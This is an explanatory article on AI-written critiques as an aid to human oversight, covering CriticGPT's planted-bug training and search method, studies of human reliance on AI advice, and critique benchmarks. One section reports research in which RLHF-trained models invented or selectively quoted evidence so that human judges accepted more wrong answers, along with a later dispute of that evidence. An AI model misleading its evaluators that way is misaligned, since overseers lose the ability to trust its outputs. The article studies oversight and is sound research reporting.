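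None of this compares the difficulty of writing code with the difficulty of checking it, so the claimed reversal has been argued for but not measured. By Song and colleagues' definition, the graders still added something. A random pick from four projects would be right about a quarter of the time, and training on projects that a grader had approved gave a better model than training on the same number of random ones (23.5 against 21.6 on the team's test). So checking can still improve on what a generator produces, even if checking thoroughly enough to trust the result now takes more effort than producing it. Other research on agents reports similar problems. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites findings that tests pass some wrong solutions and fail some right ones, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that verifying agents' work is often a bigger obstacle than the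 limits of their ability.

*The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide every question about what programs do. This is weaker support than it seems, because an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. They can reject a program they can't follow and ask for a simpler one, as long as the simpler one can still do the job.

People often can't say fully what they want until a counterexample shows them what they left out, and a good critique can supply one. Someone who asks for a booking system may not think to say that two people must not get the same seat, but will agree once a critic describes it happening.

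## CriticGPT: training a critic to find bugs in code

In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues, an OpenAI team that again included Jan Leike, trained a critic called CriticGPT to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. They used RLHF, so the critic could learn from people's ratings of its critiques. The critic in the 2022 summary study, by contrast, had learned only by imitating people and worked on a task that people already do well.

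Code suited OpenAI's plans because the company wanted models to do alignment research, much of which is programming. It also suited the experiment because people agree more easily on whether a bug is real than on whether a summary left out something important.

CriticGPT attaches each of its comments to a passage that it quotes from the answer. In one published sample, the user wants a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the folder `/safedir`. The answer relies on this check (slightly shortened):

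```python
if not absolute_file_path.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError("Access not allowed.")
```

The path `/safedir_private/passwords.txt` also starts with `/safedir`, so the function would open that file too. CriticGPT quoted the line and wrote that users could get around it with similarly named folders. It also wrote that opening files only for reading could create vulnerabilities. The first comment identifies a real security hole, but the second is a quibble at best. Much of the team's work went into getting more comments like the first without getting more like the second.

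### Planting bugs

The shared-list bug in `n_lists` comes from the team's illustration of how they collected training data. In that illustration ChatGPT's answer was correct, and a contractor rewrote one line to break it. The procedure had four steps:

1. A contractor edited an answer from ChatGPT to put in a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had just caught it in a code review.
2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the altered code three times. If it found the bug every time, they were supposed to try a trickier one, though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this.
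3. The same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three of them, and the other was the contractor's own description of the bug.
4. The team trained a reward model on the contractors' overall ratings and used it to train the critic, as in ordinary RLHF.

The contractors answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7: whether it pointed out the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained a fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the others. The published totals imply that contractors altered roughly 7,300 answers, and the training data also included critiques of about 5,700 unaltered ones.

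CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT the team compared it with started from the same pretrained model. CriticGPT then received less additional training, so more training can't explain the cases where it did better.

### Why planted bugs give cleaner data

Suppose a contractor has to compare two critiques of code in an ordinary ChatGPT answer. One claims that a function will fail on a rare kind of input, and the other only suggests a better variable name. To choose between them, the contractor must find out whether the failure is real, which is the kind of judgement that critics are supposed to help with. If both critiques miss a serious bug, the contractor may well miss it too, and may prefer whichever critique is better written. Many ordinary answers also contain no serious bug, so comparing critiques of them teaches the critic little.

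A contractor who planted a bug knows at least one thing that a good critique should contain. When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques, they agreed on the better one more often if they had a description of a known bug. McAleese and colleagues also tried training critics without any altered code. These critics did so much worse in automated tests, which used GPT-4 in place of human raters, that the team didn't pay people to evaluate them. The team suspects that disagreement among contractors made the reward model worse.

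Judging critiques without a known bug is hard for experienced engineers as well as for contractors with modest experience. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on OpenAI's later code reviewer, Trębacz (2025), who had also worked on CriticGPT, said that even very experienced engineers struggle to tell whether a comment on somebody else's code is correct. Trębacz had sometimes dismissed a comment on their own code and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right.

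However, knowing about a planted bug let contractors verify only whether a critique found that bug. They had to use their own judgment for its other claims, and they agreed less about whether a critique contained nitpicks or invented problems. They also tended to rate their own bug descriptions more generously than other contractors did.

To check that the alterations weren't obvious, the team trained discriminators to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, and accuracy rose smoothly with size. In the tenth of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Critics often explained bugs that the discriminator had missed, whereas models in the summary study had recognised flaws that they failed to explain. A discriminator's score is therefore not a reliable upper limit on what a critic can find.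 The team concluded that they couldn't use discriminators to measure everything the model knew, and left the gap between verdicts and critiques for later work.

### Getting longer critiques without more invented bugs

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the bug that matters, but also more likely to include something false. This is a trade-off between recall, the share of real flaws that a critic reports, and precision, the share of its complaints that are real. Reinforcement learning had made CriticGPT's critiques cautious, with higher precision than ChatGPT's, but they could be less complete on natural errors.

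The team therefore added a search step, which they call Force Sampling Beam Search. It needs no further training and works as follows:

1. The search program begins a critique with the marker that opens a quotation. This forces the critic to quote some passage of the answer and comment on it. The critic writes four versions.
2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
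3. The program removes the end of each and adds another opening marker, so the critic has to quote something else and comment on that. It writes four continuations of each, which makes eight new critiques.
4. The program again keeps the best two and repeats the process, until there have been four rounds and 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
5. From all 28, the program picks the critique with the highest value of

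   reward-model score + b × number of quoted passages,

   where b is a bonus that the developer sets.

The effect of the bonus is easiest to see with invented scores for three critiques of the same program.

| Critique | Reward-model score | Total with b = 0 | Total with b = 0.4 | Total with b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 1 quoted passage | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Medium, 3 quoted passages | 1.4 | 1.4 | **2.6** | 3.8 |
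| Long, 5 quoted passages | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 | **4.2** |

With no bonus, the short critique wins. The medium one wins once b passes 0.3, and the long one once b passes 0.6. The bonus is the largest drop in the reward-model score that the developer will accept for each additional quoted passage. If an extra comment describes a real bug, the score should fall very little or even rise, so the comment is kept even with a small bonus. An invented bug should lower the score more, so it is kept only when the bonus is large. This works only as far as the reward model can recognise invented bugs, which it learned to do from contractors who often disagreed about them.

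McAleese and colleagues tried four sizes of bonus, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages. They used the setting with four for most of their results. Larger bonuses made critiques more complete but also added more nitpicks and invented bugs. Combining training and search still gave a better trade-off than ordinary ChatGPT. Running the same search on ChatGPT made its critiques more complete, but they were less precise than those from the trained critic with search.

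The team didn't know which setting would be best for RLHF, because nobody had measured whether missed bugs or invented ones do more damage to the model trained on the ratings. To find out, they would have had to collect separate training data and train a model at each setting, which was too expensive.

### How the critic compared with contractors

The team used two main test sets. One contained bugs that contractors had planted, like most of the bugs used to train CriticGPT. The other contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, taken from ordinary training data where a rater had scored the answer low and pointed out a clear problem. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find.

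For comparison, contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT wrote critiques of the same answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. Other contractors then rated the critiques. These raters had a description of the known bug but didn't know who or what had written each critique.

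| Comparison | Bugs | How often raters preferred the critique named first |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against contractors | Planted | Over 80% |
| CriticGPT against contractors | ChatGPT's own | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | ChatGPT's own | 62.7% |
| Contractors with CriticGPT against contractors alone | ChatGPT's own | 60.4% |

CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when the team prompted it to write critiques. A model therefore didn't need special training to beat these reviewers on planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that contractors without help made fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge (for instance, of a particular Python library) and the difficulty of some of the bugs. They also say that it must be possible to find people who would outperform the models. The contractors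 are the relevant comparison for RLHF because their ratings trained ChatGPT, but the result provides little evidence about how the critic compares with expert reviewers.

CriticGPT's advantage was much smaller on ChatGPT's own mistakes. The published margins of error use a 69% confidence level instead of the usual 95%. At 95%, the range around the 62.8% figure would be about 58% to 67%, which still puts CriticGPT clearly ahead. CriticGPT beat ChatGPT and the contractors by almost the same margin, so raters probably considered ChatGPT's and the contractors' critiques about equally good on this test set.

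The team found that CriticGPT missed many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, which may explain part of the drop from 80% to 63%. Training on planted bugs still carried over to natural ones. Without the search step, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on ChatGPT's own mistakes than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training.

To estimate how much critic training helped, the team trained models of different sizes, some as critics and some in the ordinary way. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs under both kinds of training, but the critics missed fewer at every size. If the trend for ordinary training continued, an ordinarily trained model would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to match CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. It also applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained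 on, so the figure for natural errors could be much lower.

### Problems in "flawless" answers

The team also ran CriticGPT on a large number of ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated as flawless. Most weren't code, so CriticGPT had little training on such answers. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

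The 24% is a share of the "flawless" answers in which CriticGPT had reported a serious problem, not of all "flawless" answers. If it had reported problems in half of them, for example, 12% of all "flawless" answers would have had a confirmed problem. CriticGPT also contributed to the difference between 24% and 6% in two ways, by picking out suspicious answers and by telling contractors what to look for. Some contractors may also have accepted a complaint that was wrong. Still, this is the most realistic test in the study, because a person had already looked at each answer and found nothing. It is also useful for a developer with a limited budget, because starting with the answers whose critiques got the highest scores from the reward model raised the chance of finding a real problem and reduced the rate of invented ones.

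### Contractors working with the critic

In the summary experiment, labellers clicked a button to copy the critiques they wanted. Here the team put CriticGPT's critique into the contractor's form from the start, and the contractor could keep, edit or delete each comment and add new ones. Contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, but added their own less often.

Contractors using CriticGPT wrote much more complete critiques than contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Their critiques were more precise than CriticGPT's, with fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, but less precise than those of contractors working alone. CriticGPT alone could not match the combination of completeness and precision that contractors achieved with its help, at any setting of the search bonus.

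That helps if the contractor's job is to filter the critic's complaints. As with the summaries, though, it may not help with a flaw that the critic misses (later studies tested this kind of reliance directly). Raters also didn't clearly favour the joint critiques over CriticGPT's own. They preferred the joint critiques to those written by contractors alone 60.4% of the time, and CriticGPT's 62.8% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error.

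OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), presented the 60% figure as showing that people reviewing code with CriticGPT outperform those without it. The experiment measured which written critique another contractor preferred, not whether the people with help were better at judging the code.

### Does the critic help people choose the right program?

The team studied that question separately, and the results were mostly negative. They used difficult problems like those in programming contests, where tests show whether a solution works. Contractors saw two solutions to a problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a model-written critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the working one and couldn't run the code. They were slightly more accurate with the critiques than without, but the difference was not statistically significant.

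McAleese and colleagues suspect that the test put the critic at a disadvantage. ChatGPT rarely solved these problems, so they had sampled many attempts to get a working solution, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique. The critic was also an early version without the search step. A stronger critic might have done better, and there was room for improvement, because contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder.

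But the more direct test had also given the weaker result in the summary study. Critiques can help people find flaws without helping them choose the better answer. If critiques of both programs list several problems, a contractor who can't tell which problem is fatal is no closer to knowing which program works.

### Short programs and artificial bugs

The code in the study was short. Altered answers averaged about 400 tokens, and 95% were no longer than 660, roughly a page of code. The critic never had to follow a program across several files, and the team didn't study bugs caused by many separate lines interacting. The bug that makes the booking system sell the same seat twice could easily be of that kind. CriticGPT's rate of nitpicks and invented bugs also remained high, though lower than ChatGPT's.

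Neither main test set contained the errors that matter most for oversight, those that models make naturally and people miss. People invented the planted bugs, and a person had already caught each of ChatGPT's own mistakes. The reviews of "flawless" answers come closest to testing for such errors, but there is no list of known errors to check those reviews against.

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to plant the bugs, hoping these would look more like a model's own mistakes. Later researchers found that asking a model for a bug often gives poor results. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes bugs from GPT-4 that were obviously planted, including a text string containing the words "bug introduction". Small models trained to insert bugs did better when they wrote only the changed lines and the code around them instead of the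 whole program.

Accidental bugs may be more useful than deliberate ones. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent either break existing software on purpose or try to add a feature, and kept the attempts that made the software fail its tests. Most of the deliberate bugs fell into two groups. One was shared-object mistakes like the one in `n_lists`, a kind the instructions had suggested. The accidental bugs were more varied and closer to those in real projects.

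They then further trained a model that could already fix bugs, using worked solutions. The model had solved 49.9% of a set of 500 real software problems before this training. Training on deliberate bugs left that figure unchanged, while the same amount of training on accidental ones raised it to 51.9%. The result suggests that a bug can be hard to find and still teach a model little about ordinary mistakes. It doesn't show that OpenAI's contractors planted the wrong kind of bugs, because these models learned to fix bugs rather than write critiques, and an AI had made the deliberate bugs. Deliberate bugs remain common in research. *Tricky²* (2026) uses them because models' natural mistakes are too hard to collect in large numbers.

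### From better critiques to better models

The CriticGPT study did not test whether giving raters critiques leads to a better model. McAleese and colleagues said the ideal experiment would train one model on ratings from contractors with critiques and another on ratings from contractors without them, then compare the code the two models write. Since that was too expensive, they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They also noted that it might not, because raters who all see critiques from the same model may pick up its biases. When raters make different mistakes, some cancel out, but reinforcement learning could exploit the mistakes they share.

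The closest later evidence comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which compared three ways of collecting human preferences for training a reward model. The reward model initially averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this by 0.4 points. Giving the labellers notes about the task and guidelines for judging it raised the score by 1.1 points, and the full procedure, which also let them use search engines and leading language models, raised it by 3.2.

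The three groups of labels covered different examples, but the researchers had checked that the examples' quality differed by no more than 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be noise, but the gain of 3.2 probably isn't. The larger gain supports the idea that people produce better training data when they have help. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the language models, and nobody asked those models specifically for critiques. The benchmarks tested only the reward model, not a generator trained with it.

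Little is publicly known about whether critics like CriticGPT ever became a regular part of RLHF. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI said it was beginning to integrate such models into the process contractors use to rate answers. According to MIT News, MIT professor Dylan Hadfield-Menell told *Wired* at the time that the work might be a step towards more effective feedback in the long run. In a later, undated statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws, for example when training a new model with RLHF, but gave no results. OpenAI appears to have published no figures on how many ratings involved a critic or how the resulting models compared.

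In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT had influenced OpenAI's later code reviewer but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", because it had been built for simpler tasks.

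## What later studies found when people work with AI critiques

A rater who finds fault with every answer will catch all the bad ones but also reject all the good ones. To show that critiques make people's judgement more accurate and not just more critical, researchers have to count both the bad answers people accept and the good answers they reject. OpenAI accounted for both by asking people to choose the better of two answers, and found no clear improvement for summaries or code. Most later studies counted both kinds of mistake, but few gave people critiques in the strict sense. They tried verdicts, explanations, quoted evidence and arguments for opposing answers, and their results show how people use help from a model that is sometimes wrong.

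### Can training make errors harder to see?

People need more help if training teaches models to hide their mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

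RLHF barely raised the share of correct answers, but people approved more answers overall. With a reward model trained on ordinary chatbot preferences, the share of wrong answers to story questions that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model invented quotations or picked only those that supported its answer. On the programming task, people's error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

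In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code had cut each story, typically about 5,000 tokens long, to 482 tokens. In more than 85% of cases, that left too little text to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. After they fixed both problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

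The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. The original study still shows that a model can learn to fool human judges when it has little chance of learning the right answer, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

### Trusting the model too much or too little

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, measures two ways an assistant's help can fail. Under-reliance is when the assistant is right but the person still gives the wrong answer. Over-reliance is when the assistant is wrong and the person does worse with its help than without it.

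Either mistake can leave a team worse off than the model alone. Suppose a model answers 200 yes-or-no questions and gets 180 right. A person reviews the answers and overturns 8 of the 20 wrong ones, but also 9 of the 180 right ones. The team ends up with 179 right answers, one fewer than the model had. In general, if the model is right with probability p, and the person overturns a share c of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, the team beats the model only when

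(1 − p) × c > p × f.

In the example, c is 40% and f is 5%. The same reviewer would raise a model with only 120 right answers to 146. As models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more right answers that they might mistakenly change.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave each of 192 people four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly, and participants knew it was right most of the time. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying its direct answers.

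Recchia and colleagues also summarise a review of 106 earlier experiments, in which teams of people and AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, but better than either alone when the people were stronger. The experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, did not show the overall loss.

Bowman and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in 2022, when people who talked to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia's team reanalysed those data and concluded that participants' own knowledge had probably contributed to the improvement. On factual questions, people could answer what they knew and defer to the model on everything else. This strategy raises scores without making people better at spotting the model's errors, and it works less well as models come to know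 more than their users.

### Evidence, reasoning or a verdict

Jain and colleagues used an AI fact-checker to judge sentences from chatbot answers. For each sentence, it searched the web, quoted sources, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The researchers compared nine kinds of help to test which parts of the AI's output would help people with those sentences.

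| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Verdict and confidence | Significantly better than no help | Significantly worse than no help |
| Verdict alone | Significantly better than no help | No significant change |
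| Arguments for opposing verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing raters the evidence, reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right, but it caused some of the worst over-reliance when the AI was wrong. Only showing search results with quoted evidence significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Reasoning is the part most like a critique, because it explains which claims in the sentence the evidence supports. Adding it to the evidence, with or without a verdict, gave no significant overall gain.

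The best system let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to several people, along with the evidence. It reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when those people had no help. In a later round, the pool of raters had more practice and their unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

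### Does a choice of answers help?

People might think more and defer less if they see several possible answers instead of a single verdict. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini considered most likely, each with an explanation. On questions where the model was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but only by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

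Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a worse pattern in a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including questions about whether a model was lying and whether an AI agent's plan was safe. One form of help was up to three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model, shown in random order and without the model's confidence. In the other, a Gemini model split the task into parts and suggested answers to most of them.

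Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with candidate answers. On questions that Gemini got wrong alone, it fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with subtasks. With help, people did better on questions the models got right, which offset these losses in the overall averages. For detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

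Sometimes the list included the correct answer, but the model had ranked a wrong one first. In these cases, people who picked from the list chose the correct answer only 11% of the time on the lying questions. They couldn't see the ranking, so the wrong answer's explanation may have been more convincing.

These comparisons were observational, so the help may not have caused the whole drop. In Xu's study, by contrast, accuracy on the model's errors rose slightly. This may be because Xu's team tested this help only where the model had low confidence, and a model's arguments may be less persuasive in those cases.

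### Critiques of critiques

When a critique is too hard to judge, someone can criticise the critique, which is the idea behind debate. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) with 32 graduates and sets of 64 exam questions.

In their version, a critic compares two answers, explains which reasoning holds up and gives its own answer. At the next level, someone compares two such critiques and answers again. When people did every step, accuracy on school maths rose from 66% for first answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. Much of this gain came from the extra work put into each question. A majority vote among five people's first answers, which takes about as much effort as a critique of critiques, reached 82%. On English reading, for the same total effort, voting among critiques did as well as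 adding another level.

The researchers then had models write the answers and critiques, using harder questions on which the models outperformed the participants.

| Questions and model | Person alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Maths, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
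| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Seeing the model's answers improved accuracy the most. Adding critiques then raised it by up to eight points in three of the four cases, while the last level lowered it in three of the four. One question is worth about 1.6 points here, so several of these changes amount to one or two questions. People were more accurate than the material they were judging in ten of the twelve comparisons, though often only slightly. These results modestly support using one round of critique, but they give little evidence that each further level makes judgement easier.

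A much larger experiment used AI to criticise critiques written by people. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) studied 44,831 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. They randomly assigned about half of the reviews to receive private feedback from an AI system. The system asked reviewers to make vague complaints specific, pointed them to passages they seemed to have missed, and flagged unprofessional remarks. One of its steps removed superficial or nitpicky feedback.

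Reviewers edited 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Researchers who didn't know which version was which rated the revised reviews as clearer and more informative than the originals. Being selected for feedback lengthened the average review by about 14 words. Reviews edited after feedback grew by 80 words, but the reviewers who edited them may have been unusually conscientious.

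This is good evidence that people will act on AI criticism of their own work. It does not show that they judged the papers more accurately, and for much of peer review nobody could check whether a judgment was accurate. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, point out that reviewers have no reliable way to verify qualities such as novelty at the time they decide. They propose that someone other than the reviewer check that a review's important claims are clear and supported before those claims can influence the decision.

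### What kind of help works best

Showing people quoted evidence without a verdict has worked best so far, because it helped them when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. But this finding comes mainly from one fact-checking study, in which the advantage disappeared with practice. None of these experiments directly compared quoted evidence with a critique that names a single flaw.

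A critique can give the rater evidence to check, as the test for `n_lists` does, or only state a verdict, like "The function handles lists incorrectly." The studies suggest that critiques a rater can check are safer, though nobody has tested this directly.

Completeness and advice on how to fix a flaw may matter too. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained people criticised a model's video captions, and the model then rewrote them. The resulting captions were more accurate than those from earlier methods in which people edited captions by hand. Models trained on these critiques also did better when the critiques were accurate, complete and constructive. But the critiques were used to revise captions, and a rater who only has to judge an answer may have little use for a suggested fix.

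Showing people opposing arguments has had mixed results. In the *Confirmation bias* experiment, people who first read the model's arguments for both answers did better when its direct answer was wrong, but not significantly better overall. In the fact-checking study, opposing arguments made no significant difference either way.

The studies also disagree about whether combining people's answers with a model's beats the model alone. Jain's team found a gain of 3.6 points, while Xu and colleagues found a gain of 0.4 when people worked without help. Shi and colleagues found an average loss of 0.3 points compared with whichever of the two was better alone. The AI's confidence predicted well when a person would do better at fact-checking, but it was much less useful on the wider range of tasks. Shi's team suggests asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's advice, which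 might keep them from abandoning some of their corrections.

Most of these experiments also score only whether a person reached the right verdict, not whether the person found the real flaw. A rater who rejects a faulty program because of a bug that doesn't exist counts as a success. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) identifies this weakness in oversight research generally.

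## How critique ability is measured

Researchers use "critique ability" for at least four skills: telling right answers from wrong ones, locating the error, explaining it correctly, and writing a critique that leads to a better answer. A model can have one of these skills without the others. Many benchmarks (fixed sets of test items) for AI critics record only the verdict on whether an answer is right, so they don't measure the other three skills.

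### One wrong solution and five critiques

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, give an example in which a model has to find a whole number n from 0 to 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Shortened, its solution runs:

1. Cosine repeats every 360°.
2. 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
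4. Cosine is the same for an angle and its negative, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°, and n = 28.

The formula in step 3 is missing a minus sign, because cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, but that means cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so n = 360 − 208 = 152.

Here are five invented critiques of this solution:

| Critique | Right verdict | Right step | Right explanation | Leads to 152? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
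| "The answer is wrong." | Yes | No | No | No more than a second attempt would |
| "Step 2 is wrong, because 568 − 360 is not 208." | Yes | No | No | Unlikely |
| "Step 3 is wrong, because cosine is not symmetric about 180°." | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| "Step 3 is wrong, because cos(180° − θ) is −cos θ." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| "Step 3 is wrong. Use cos θ = cos(360° − θ)." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very likely |

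All five critiques pass a test that checks only their verdicts. The fourth gives a correct explanation, but a generator that follows it gets only as far as −cos 28° and still has to find an angle with that cosine. A critique can also lead to a better answer without explaining anything, for instance by stating that n is 152.

### Right or wrong

Two research groups built tests of a critic's verdicts, and both called them CriticBench. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, collected about 3,000 model-written answers to school maths problems, coding tasks and questions that invite common misconceptions. Programs checked the answers by comparing numbers, running tests or matching a multiple-choice key. The researchers chose convincing wrong answers, such as the mistake a model made most often. The critic wrote an analysis and then a verdict, but only the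 verdict counted towards its score. Luo and colleagues justify this by arguing that models that reason correctly also tend to reach correct conclusions.

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CriticBench*, tested 17 models on 3,800 answers from five areas, including maths, code and common sense. Simple rules labelled each answer, GPT-4 checked the labels, and people settled the disagreements. The score, called F1, combines precision and recall, counting whole answers instead of single complaints:

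F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Lin and colleagues use random guessing, which has an F1 of 50.8, as their baseline. But because 51.6% of the answers were wrong, a critic that called every answer wrong would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 51.6% and an F1 of 68.1. Of the general models, only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored above 68.1, and GPT-3.5 did so with only one of the three prompts. A score in the 50s or 60s is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise errors.

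Verdicts also depend on a model's overall tendency to call answers wrong, which can change with the prompt. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, called 22% of the answers wrong when asked for only a verdict, but under 5% when asked to write an analysis first.

### Finding the wrong step

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to maths problems, from school level to olympiads. The critic must identify the first wrong step or state that there is none. Zheng and colleagues count only the first error because later steps may follow correctly from a false one, as step 4 does in the cosine example.

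One measure of critique ability is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, the same type of average used in F1. A critic that finds fault with every solution scores zero because its accuracy on correct ones is zero.

Mathematicians with doctoral-level expertise marked the errors. They hesitated so often on hard problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. At least three experts had to agree on each solution, and the researchers discarded about 30%, mostly for lack of agreement. The benchmark therefore leaves out the most disputable errors, which are probably the ones where a critic would help most.

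The experts also found wrong steps in some solutions whose final answer was right: 3.5% of them for school problems and 51.8% for the hardest set of olympiad-level problems. A test that labels solutions by their final answer, as Luo and colleagues did, would mark a critic down for reporting these errors. Their maths problems came from the school-level set, so few of their labels can have been wrong for this reason, but the same method would work badly on harder maths.

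### Naming the error

For the *FindTheFlaws* datasets, Recchia and colleagues had experts describe or locate the errors in most of the flawed solutions, so that they could test whether a critic that rejects a solution does so for the right reason. One dataset contains 191 difficult science questions, each with a correct solution and a deliberately misleading one. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

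| Model | Flawed solutions it rejected | Flawed solutions where it found the marked error | Correct solutions it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 31.4% | 45.8% |

OpenAI's o3-mini rejected nearly every flawed solution, but in at least a third of those cases it did not identify the error the experts had marked. It also rejected 44.5% of the correct solutions. These results undermine the argument that a correct verdict is a good proxy for a correct explanation.

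Some of the gap comes from the test itself, since experts can reasonably disagree about where a misleading argument first goes wrong. Even a model shown the correct and flawed solutions side by side, labelled as such, picked the marked error only 73.8% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 65.4% is quite good by comparison.

The hardest task used explanations that reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. The best model found the fault in 23.6% of them, and a human programmer described the same fault as another programmer in only 26.4%. When skilled people agree so rarely, a developer can learn little about the critic from a low score.

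### Getting a better answer

*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers nine tasks, including translation, summarisation, chat, maths and code. In one experiment, the researchers had two models revise the same flawed answers using critiques from different sources, then measured how many of the revised maths and code answers were right.

| Source of the critique | Revised by InternLM2-20B | Revised by Llama-2-70B |
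|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | 10.3% | 12.5% |
| People, editing GPT-4 drafts | 50.5% | 42.3% |

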